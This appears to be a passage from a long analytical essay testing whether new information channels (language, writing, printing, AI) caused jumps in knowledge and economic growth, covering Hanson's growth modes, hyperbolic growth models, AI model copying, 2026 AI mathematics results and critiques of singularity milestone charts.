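Hilbert and López (2011) estimated storage itself for the late twentieth century in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They added up 60 kinds of technology, from books and vinyl records to hard disks, and converted everything to compressed bits so that a wasteful file format would not count as extra information. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012), a follow-up with slightly revised figures, put storage at 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007. An exabyte is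 a billion billion bytes, and a byte is eight bits. Capacity therefore doubled about every three years, some thirty times as fast as book production did in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

The market research firm IDC estimated storage capacity at 6.8 zettabytes, or 6,800 exabytes, in 2020, according to StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020). That is 22 times the 2007 figure, although IDC may count bits differently. IDC expected capacity to grow about 18 per cent a year up to 2024, which would double it roughly every four years.

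By Hilbert and López's figure for 2007, the world could store about 250 million times as much as Hawking's national library. Most of that can't be new knowledge. Hilbert and López counted the full capacity of devices, including empty disks, because they had no reliable data on how full the disks were. They also didn't separate originals from copies. They point out that the DNA in one adult's body could hold more than all the world's devices could in 2007, but this counts the same genome some 60 trillion times, once for each cell. A single copy would fit on a compact disc or two.

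IDC estimated that people and machines keep only 1 to 2 per cent of the data they create or copy each year, StorageNewsletter reports. The series shows capacity growing very fast and fairly steadily from 1986, but it starts too late to show when that growth began, and it does not measure what people learned.

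## Whether the jumps show up in population and economic growth

Nobody has measured how much people knew in each century, but economists have estimated population and output, in one case going back two million years. Useful knowledge should affect both. If farmers learn to keep mice out of their grain, for example, the same fields can feed more children. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so better techniques mostly increased the population rather than incomes. If language, writing or printing made useful knowledge accumulate faster, population or output should eventually have grown faster too. We can therefore use these estimates to test the fourth step in the argument, that a new channel caused each jump, although they miss knowledge that affects neither population nor output, such as the words of a longer epic poem.

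### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided this history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. He used a 54-point series of world output, which he made by replacing the earliest figures in a series from DeLong (1998) with newer estimates.

Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponential terms. The largest term dominates the total until a smaller but faster-growing one overtakes it. Four terms fitted the series with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up continuously, had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The table gives the figures from Hanson's revision of May 2000.

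| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Growth in output it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | About 400 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | About 180 times |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | About 9 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | More than 79 times |

Hanson could not match the 58-year term to any change in how people lived. It seemed to be there only because a simple sum can't produce a slow transition from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

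output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, total output is the plain sum of the modes. When *a* is very large, total output equals that of the largest mode, so growth switches suddenly. When *a* is close to zero, the modes blend over a long time. Economists would expect a high *a* where two ways of living compete for the same land, as hunting and farming do, and a low *a* where each helps the other, as when better farming frees workers for factories.

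Three modes were now enough, and the average error was 1.7 per cent. Hunters doubled their output every 224,000 years and farmers every 909. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, with *a* at 2.4. Industry doubled its output every 6.3 years, but its transition, with *a* at 0.094, was so slow that the industrial mode would not equal the farming mode until 2020.

Hanson preferred this version, but later growth does not support it. When two modes are equal, the formula makes the growth rate the average of theirs, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied long-run growth, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. DeLong's series includes an extra fourfold rise since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods, a correction DeLong calls somewhat arbitrary. A similar correction would shorten the 19 years to about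 16, still longer than the fit implies.

### Extrapolating to a next mode

Hanson estimated how fast a next mode might be by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one had. In the version with overlapping modes, the past speed-ups range from about 150 to 240 times. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years, because the 58-year term splits the latest speed-up into two smaller ones.

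Hanson dated the next transition by assuming that the present growth mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. The sum of exponentials then gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. The overlapping version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson wrote. Counting only the newest mode's growth while it dominates moves those two dates to 2067 and 2075.

Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The overlapping version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020.

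The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks rests on three past speed-ups, one of which compares human output with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson admits that these two measures are not directly comparable. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days rather than years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes this as a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any regular pattern.

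### Where language, writing and printing fall

Neither fit has a separate mode for language. The hunting mode runs from two million BC to about 4700 BC, which is later than any date proposed for the origin of language. Writing, from about 3350 BC, and Gutenberg's press, from about 1450, both fall within the farming mode. The two clearest speed-ups came with farming and industry, neither of which appears on the usual lists of information channels.

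The population estimates are too sparse to count as evidence against an effect of language on growth. Hanson had only two from before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at 750,000 BC. The usual figure for 10,000 BC is four million. On average, then, population doubled about every 220,000 years in the first interval and every 250,000 in the second. The second interval contains most of the proposed dates for language. But all three estimates would be the same if population had stayed at half a million until 100,000 BC and then doubled every 30,000 years.

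The figures may also be wrong. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) traced the half million to a calculation that multiplies an inhabited area by a population density. The correct product is 9.65 million, more than twice the estimate for 10,000 BC. The estimate of 10,000 people at two million BC comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, so it may leave out people who have no living descendants.

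The older figures by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which Hanson discarded, seem to show a gradual speed-up instead. Deevey put the population at 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. The doubling time falls from 233,000 years to 158,000, and then to 58,000 for the last stretch before farming. Someone could credit language with part of this speed-up. Hanson called these figures "forty year old speculations", but Roodman kept them because nobody had obviously improved on them.

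The farming and industrial transitions were abrupt only by a generous standard. In his Overcoming Bias post *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson says that each took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time. By that standard, the change to farming could have taken up to 57,000 years and the change to industry up to about 215 years, or nearly nine generations.

### Seeds, trade routes and scientific societies

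Hanson later proposed causes for these speed-ups in *A History Of Foom* on Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in growth). Many things changed at about the same time in each transition, so it is hard to tell which change made the others possible.

For the first humans, Hanson chose the ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably, which let useful habits build up without genetic change. Hanson thought ritual was clearly important to this, and that language, cooking, travel and friendly neighbours helped but "may not have been essential".

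Long trade routes were key to farming because they carried domesticated seeds and animals. Someone who receives a better variety of wheat gets the results of generations of breeding without learning how the breeders did it. Traders could also find farmers more easily than foragers because farmers stayed in one place. Many crops and animals were useful across a wide range of environments.

Hanson suggested that networks of specialists explain the jump to industrial growth. In his account, the first gains of the industrial revolution came on farms. Amateur scientists ran small trials and reported the results through societies, meetings and journals to people growing similar crops elsewhere. These networks spread improvements faster than trade in seeds could, and they worked even better for machines, which depend less on local soil and weather than crops do.

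Hanson concluded that growth sped up each time mainly because people had a better way to share innovations. This supports the fourth step of the argument in a general form, because all three changes moved information between people. But it puts the breaks in different places. If Hanson is right, farming sped up growth partly because seeds were carried along new routes. Seeds don't appear on lists of information channels, but they carry genetic information, the oldest channel of all. Specialist networks did use writing and print, but writing was already about 5,000 years old by then and the press about 300, so the change was in who wrote to whom and about what.

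Some numerical evidence supports the role of specialists. Hanson reports that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The economy later reached a similar pace. Hanson calls this only weak evidence. There were also few journals in 1750, and small numbers often grow quickly for a while.

The account of the first humans has a problem with dates. Hanson's hunting mode begins two million years ago, but the stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied did not become clearly more complex than what untrained people could make until about 600,000 years ago. Either reliable copying began long before it became visible in stone tools, or something else, such as larger brains or the move into new territory, drove the early growth.

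Energy is another possible explanation for industrial growth. Before people burned coal on a large scale, nearly all their power came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade made English wages high while coal was cheap, so it was worth inventing labour-saving machines in England. Better communication could have helped, but in Allen's account it did not start industrial growth.

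### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 for a single process with no separate modes. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, so a larger population has more ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once. And when most people live near subsistence, better techniques soon lead to more people, who have more ideas in turn. The growth rate then rises with size:

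growth rate = s × (size)ᴮ

If the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B, growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is above zero. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population over the million years to 1960, so each doubling of population would multiply the growth rate by about 2.3.

Such curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

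Roodman's version covers world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and includes chance events, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that change the economy's size and therefore its later growth. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. When Roodman ran the fitted model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one simulated history and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. In runs starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Since real output can't become infinite, Roodman reads this result as a sign of instability.

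If this model is right, the farming and industrial revolutions were "gentle undulations" on one long curve, and growth sped up mostly because there were more people and more output, without needing a new information channel at each step. But Roodman does not apply the model to language. Roodman argues that techniques such as the hand-axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors, while speech let ideas spread to anyone. This is part of the reason the main series starts at 10,000 BC. The start date therefore rests partly on the assumption that language mattered, and the series has no data from before language that could test it.

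The curve also underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution. When the model was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output at the next two dates, 1870 and 1913, was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the data up to the previous date. Since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar pattern in DeLong's series, where growth rose as the economy grew, then fell well behind the trend in the twentieth century.

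### Are the early figures good enough?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reviewed the evidence for hyperbolic growth and concluded that the early data can't distinguish a smooth curve from separate growth modes. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six datasets it compares as "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the ancient figures, acknowledged that they occasionally made numbers up.

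Garfinkel also objected that fitting the whole series proves little, because the fit would give a B above zero even if growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2 per cent afterwards. Distinguishing such a single jump from a long-running acceleration requires figures from before the industrial revolution. For those, Garfinkel's estimate of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth (B = 0) and ends just below Roodman's value. Giving longer intervals more weight pushed B above zero, but mostly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

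In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but still favoured continuous acceleration. A model with three modes has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits poorly after 1500, when the data are best. Christiano suspected that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because historians have always told the story that way.

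Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether B equals 1, when any value above zero mathematically leads to a singularity. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes but saw no theory behind Hanson's sum. Taken literally, the sum implies that the industrial economy already existed in miniature two million years ago and has been doubling since.

Garfinkel's best evidence for a break is that Britain industrialised before China. If more people meant more ideas, China should have been first, because it had roughly 30 times Britain's population. But China made little technical progress while Britain was inventing most of the new machinery. The comparison also counts against any simple claim that printing caused the speed-up, because China had been printing for about a thousand years by then.

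### Could slow diffusion hide an effect of writing?

Writing might have raised growth without leaving a visible break. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, pointed out in the same discussion that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. The work of the first scribes was a far smaller part of their economy than manufacturing was in 1300.

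Suppose that people who used written records produced one ten-thousandth of world output in 3350 BC, and that writing made their output double every 300 years while everyone else's doubled every 860. Their share of world output would then double about every 460 years, reaching about a sixth by 1700. Writing could therefore have nearly tripled the growth rate among the people who used it while barely affecting world totals for five thousand years.

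A much larger effect would have been visible. If the written part had doubled every 58 years, like Hanson's unexplained term, it would have overtaken the rest of the economy by about 2500 BC. So the growth of the eighteenth century can't simply be the delayed result of a fast process that began with the first tablets. Something else had to change, even if that change depended on writing.

Errors in the data could hide a modest effect even if it reached everyone at once. Over 3,000 years, world output grows about elevenfold if it doubles every 860 years and more than nineteenfold if it doubles every 700. The second total is about 75 per cent larger than the first, which matches the margin of error that Roodman cites for the population of AD 1 alone.

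Comparing regions would be a better test than refitting the world total. People invented writing independently in at least four places, up to 3,000 years apart. If writing speeds up growth after a delay, growth should pick up some centuries after each of those dates, with a larger increase where more people learned to read. Regions of similar size and farming methods that had no script should not show the same change at the same time. Scripts tended to appear in societies that were already large, so the evidence would have to be a rise in the growth rate after writing, not just a large population.

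Roodman considered separate regional series but found the written estimates too sparse, especially for the Americas before European contact. Archaeologists can also estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, from each century. Most of the studies Garfinkel reviewed show population growing rapidly at about the time intensive farming began in a region, often then levelling off or falling. Christiano doubted that such counts could track population while people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Both also change when a society becomes literate.

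## How AI systems copy and add to knowledge

Step 5 of the argument is that AI is a new channel of the same kind as speech and writing. AI does provide a new way to transfer information, because an engineer can copy everything one model has learned onto another computer. But AI differs from speech and writing because this channel connects machines, and because AI systems also produce knowledge themselves.

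### Copying a trained model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a computer measures the error and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many rounds, the parameters hold what the model has learned. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has a second model with the same abilities.

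Nobody can copy a person's knowledge this way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has often drawn this contrast in lectures. A person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and those strengths are useful only in that brain, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher can only say or do something and hope the pupil's connections change until the pupil can do the same.

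Copying a model passes Jablonka and Lamb's test for heredity, since a changed parameter in the original appears in every copy. In one way it resembles copying genes more than speech, because the machinery copies the sequence without interpreting it. But the copied model also keeps what the original learned, while a genome leaves out what the parents learned during their lives.

Copying a model also avoids the losses that come with teaching, because the thousandth copy is as good as the first. In the flint-working experiment at St Andrews, by contrast, the benefits of instruction had faded by the fifth person in each chain.

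### Pooling what the copies learn

Copies can also combine what they learn from different material. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model each process a different page. Each copy's computer works out a list of corrections, *g*, with one entry for every parameter. The computers then average the lists and apply the result to all the copies:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) ÷ 1,000

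Here η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned from all 1,000 pages. Averaging loses nothing, because one copy processing all the pages together would have made exactly the same correction. A thousand people who had each read a different page would have to tell one another what they had read.

This works because the copies start each round with the same parameters. Models trained separately may store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging their parameters can then destroy it. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one parameter and then by a second. With parameters 1 and 6, it multiplies the input by 6, and so does a model with parameters 6 and 1. Averaging the two models makes both parameters 3.5, so the combined model multiplies by 12.25 instead of 6.

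This kind of pooling happens during training, so a copy that works out a clever method while helping one user does not automatically pass it to the others. Developers can save the conversation and train on it later, or they can use an old channel, writing, and put the method in a file that other copies consult.

### Eighty seconds or 6,500 years

Take a hypothetical model with 10¹² parameters at 8 bits each, and a fast network link that carries 100 gigabits, or 10¹¹ bits, a second. Sending the model takes

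10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 80 seconds

Someone speaking at 39 bits a second, the rate Coupé and colleagues measured, would have to talk nonstop for about 6,500 years to convey the same number of bits. At the lower estimate of 13 bits a second, it would take three times as long.

The arithmetic is right, but bits in a model file are not comparable to bits of speech. An untrained model with random parameters also takes 80 seconds to send, even though it contains no knowledge. File size measures how much the model could hold, just as Robertson's capacities measure how much each level of civilization could hold. The figures for speech, by contrast, already leave out some or most of what a listener could have predicted.

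Suppose an engineer trains the model on one new novel and sends the updated parameters to another computer. The novel holds about 400,000 bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, so the engineer sends 20 million bits for every bit that could be new. Sending the novel itself at that size would be far quicker, taking four millionths of a second. But copying the parameters saves the second computer the work of learning from the text, which can be enormous. Doctors, for example, can easily buy medical textbooks but have to spend years studying them.

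Copying an AI model spreads knowledge without adding to the total, just as printing a thousand Bibles did. It also doesn't help people learn faster, because the information in a model still reaches them mostly as text or speech, which they read or listen to at the same speed as before.

### A third transformation or a cultural technology?

In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Stanford University physicist Qi (2026) counts AI as the third great change in how information moves on Earth, after life and language. Qi points out that complex information no longer needs a human brain to process it, which is close to Bentley and O'Brien's third tipping point. But Qi puts more weight on know-how, the practical judgement that people find hard to write down.

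A scientific paper can describe an experiment that worked, but it usually leaves out the failed attempts, the practical tricks and how to tell whether an odd reading is a mistake or a discovery. Students have had to learn these by working beside an expert. Qi thinks models can learn some of this know-how from written records and from working with people, and that developers can then distribute it widely. Researchers might publish an AI agent along with a paper, so that readers could ask it why the researchers chose one approximation over another.

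Qi gives no figures for how much know-how has spread in this way, and some of the limits Qi lists weaken the case. Models struggle with real research because their training data leaves out the fine details of specialised work. Know-how consists largely of those details, so the hard part may be getting them into a model. Qi's remedy is to use AI in everyday research, where it would be exposed to failed trials and the behaviour of real instruments.

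Qi also says that models' views on the same problem are often very similar, even when users prompt them to adopt different personalities. This could limit how much copying adds. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI. In its example, 1,000 running copies that multiply tenfold each year become 100 million in five years. According to the article, the paper's central claim is that growth in computing power could produce superintelligence even if no model ever exceeded human ability. Kremer's model of growth similarly links more people to more ideas, but it assumes that extra people have ideas of their own. If most copies tried the same approach first, 100 million of them could have far fewer ideas than 100 million people.

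Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out the opposing view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think large models are a new way for people to use what others have found out, as writing and print were. They consider it a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. They also compare them to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into something simpler, such as a price.

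Their view fits step 5 better than Qi's. If AI is a cultural technology like print, it is the same kind of channel, and print is a reasonable guide to what it will do. Printing hugely increased the number of copies but brought no measured jump in the growth of knowledge. If Qi is right, AI differs from speech and writing in an important way, so their history is a weaker guide to its effects.

The two views differ most over who adds new knowledge. AI's results in mathematics are a useful test, because a library can't prove a theorem.

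### What 4,000 problems showed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that the papers covered 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. It included complete computer-checked proofs for 42 per cent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

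Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long, one copy would have needed 500 days to work through the whole list. A thousand copies could have done it in 12 hours. A human mathematician with the same skill would have needed years to train each assistant.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised some of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments from mathematicians, he describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that use it appear in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

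This supports part of what Farrell and colleagues say, because the model drew on something people had already worked out. But nobody had used it to solve those two problems. Mathematicians also build on one another's tricks, and we count what they prove as new. By the same standard, the model added to knowledge, which print never did by itself, so the comparison with print now covers only part of what these systems do.

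A larger stock of knowledge does not immediately change what people can do. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in the 372 papers, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could do many new things with them, some of practical value. People would first have to understand those ideas, unless they leave that to AI as well.

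### Was the human take-off a one-time gain?

Even if AI can add knowledge, it may not repeat the rapid growth of human culture. Some people expected AI to make a sudden leap in ability because human ancestors seemed to have made one. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Jan Kulveit debated this in 2023, and Pope argued that the human leap had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

Pope starts by noting that a brain learns far faster than natural selection can change a species. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. Young animals learn some things from their elders, but Pope argues that the amount stopped growing long ago, so each generation gets the same head start beyond its genes. Human ancestors then became able to pass on more and more, and learning began to accumulate across generations. In the threshold model of cumulative culture, this would be when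 f + b passed 1.

Pope thinks this could happen only once. AI developers have always been able to keep what earlier work produced, because they train new models on the written record and reuse old data and methods. No vast store of learning vanishes each generation, so a small change could not suddenly save one.

Kulveit replied that nobody understands the human case well enough to draw that conclusion. Other animals don't seem to use all their capacity to learn. A young ape could probably learn much more by watching its elders than it does, so the limit may be that the drawbacks of learning more outweigh the benefits. Kulveit also saw no reason to assume that early humans were much better than other species at passing on information.

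The decisive change might instead have been a better way of using existing channels. Kulveit gives the example of a telephone line, where a voice call uses very little of the wires' capacity and adding a modem at each end lets the same wires carry much more. By the late 1990s, a modem could receive up to 56,000 bits a second over an ordinary line, more than a thousand times the rate of speech. If symbolic language was this kind of upgrade, AI could still get a similar one, even though it already has plenty of data.

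The evidence on early humans supports Kulveit's caution, since the proposed dates for language differ widely and the stone tools show no clear moment of take-off. Pope may still be right that a population can cross the threshold only once, provided it never falls back below it. But growth can speed up again after that, for example if the population begins to keep perfect records.

AI development may have a gap like the one Pope describes in animals. In April 2026, Qi named the inability to learn in real time as the most important weakness of current systems. Much of what a copy works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless somebody saves it. These lessons would start to build up if developers found a reliable way to keep and pool them.

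### Has mathematics sped up?

Mathematics is a good place to look for a change in the accumulation rate because little is lost once a theorem "stays proven" (djbinder, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, for instance, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

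The five questions for a claimed jump have better answers here than they did for language or writing. The measure is close to accumulation because it counts each new result once, though it covers only one field and treats all problems as equal. It also gives a ratio, since 32 results in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the 1992 to 2025 average of less than one a year.

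The change took months, a tiny fraction of a human generation. Nobody has calculated the earlier doubling time of mathematical knowledge, but unless it was also a matter of months, the change was abrupt by that measure too.

The interval effect can't explain it. Even if nobody resolved another problem on the list for the next six months, the total for the full year would still be eight times the record. AI also didn't get its results mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

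Lists of solved problems can also mislead by recording solutions years late. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" on the site, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Such delays can seriously distort counts of obscure questions, but they matter much less for the hundred that mathematicians discuss most.

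Six months of results can't show whether the change will last, and the fixed list of problems can't be used to track it for long. At 64 solved a year, the remaining 68 would run out in about 13 months. AI may be working through a backlog that built up over decades, in which case the rate could fall once the problems within its reach are solved. That would be a large one-off gain in knowledge rather than a jump. Telling the two apart would require tracking how quickly people and AI systems solve new problems as they are posed.

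Even if the rise lasted, its cause would be uncertain. Copying let OpenAI try thousands of problems at once, and pooling helped train the model. But better reasoning could have raised the rate without any change in how information passes between models. Step 4 of the argument has the same difficulty with language and writing.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

A speed-up could also occur in AI research itself, where it could lead to further speed-ups. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The company was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

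The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account the next month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of new models.

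The safety report's figures, as reported by The News International, help explain how both could be true. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose it takes up 30 per cent of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The team then finishes its projects about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 per cent takes as long as before. The gain is smaller if people still have to guide most of the changes. AI could therefore be a major factor in the lab's progress without having changed its overall pace much, especially if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Its contribution could also have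 grown since the report's data were collected.

Judged by the five questions, both accounts are weak evidence of a jump. AI's share of the code and the number of releases don't measure how much the lab learns in a year, only how much of the coding AI does and how often the company launches something. Kavukcuoglu cites a "major factor" without giving a ratio. The rise in AI's share of the code took only five months, but nobody can yet say whether it will lead to a lasting rise in the pace of research. Release counts are especially prone to the interval effect, because companies often release several versions of a model close together and then none for months. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from 13 October to 18 November, which is a rate of about 40 a year.

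## Where the inference from past jumps to a singularity fails

The first five steps of the argument are that genes are slow, that language abruptly raised the accumulation rate, that writing did so again, that a new channel was the cause each time, and that AI is another such channel. Even if all five were true, the sixth step, that people should expect another abrupt rise, would still need support, because a past pattern continues only if its causes are still at work. Forecasters who go further and predict a singularity often rely on a chart of historical milestones.

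### Charts that point to the present

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of the galaxy to the late twentieth century. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step representing a tenfold change in the number of years. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which Kurzweil took to mean that change has been accelerating for billions of years.

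It is easy to get such a line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian names one event for each factor of ten in age:

| Age of event (years) | Time to next event (years) | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |

Every gap is 0.9 times the age, so

log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9)

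which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. A historian in AD 1000 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, pointing at AD 1000.

People may well choose events roughly like this, because they remember recent times in more detail. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber described how the intervals between notable events seem to shrink towards zero over 40,000 years, then asked whether this only reflected how people divide their memory among past events.

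One of Kurzweil's charts used data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who came to reject the idea of a singularity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says he merged 302 dates from 15 timelines into 28 milestones. He admits that only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also says that fading memory alone could explain the pattern. A friend had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

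Modis's dates look much like the historian's. The gap between one milestone and the next is typically about half the earlier milestone's age. Every gap from the Big Bang onwards is between 35 and 75 per cent of that age, except the last, which is 90 per cent.

The same list would have been just as alarming in 1500. Writing and the wheel were then about 4,400 years old, and Greek democracy had followed them after about 2,500 years. Democracy was about 1,900 years old, and the number zero had followed it after about 1,000 years. Zero was about 940 years old, and the Renaissance had followed it after about 900 years. Because the Renaissance had just begun, the line would have suggested milestones were about to arrive every few years. But the next one on the list, the industrial revolution, came more than 300 years after the Renaissance.

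In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's charts forward by the 30 years it left out and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly used Drum's chart in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

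Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot include future dates. A forecaster has to plot the trend against ordinary time and show that technology can sustain it. The charts, he wrote, show only that change accelerated in the past. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means the charts are no evidence for a future date. They are not good evidence of past acceleration either, unless someone chose the events by a rule that didn't depend on their age.

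A better defence is that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov found the same pattern in a list he compiled from different sources, without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted almost the same hyperbolic curve to both lists. The curve for Modis's list explains 99.9 per cent of the variation and reaches infinity in 2029, and the curve for Panov's reaches it in 2027.

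But two people working independently can still share a bias, especially if both rely on histories that cover recent centuries in more detail. The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the gaps range from billions of years to decades. Over that range, even the simple rule that each gap is half the milestone's age explains more than 99 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale, although its estimate of the last gap is far off.

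The curve also hardly depends on when language began. In 2012 Modis placed spoken language in a cluster of events about 2.2 million years ago and dated the control of fire to after the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones, with language at 300,000 years ago and fire at 700,000 years ago. Modis found a smooth curve both times. If the date of language can move by nearly two million years without spoiling the fit, the fit doesn't test whether language sped anything up.

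Modis also uses the gaps to calculate how much each milestone changed the world. He defines importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumes that all milestones are equally important, so the change equals a constant divided by the gap. On the 2026 list, this makes the Renaissance about 1,400 times as great a change as fire, only because the next milestone came 287 years later instead of 400,000.

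The acceleration of the last few centuries still appears in estimates of population and output, which grew much faster after 1800 than before. Those estimates do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

### Few cases, all from one history

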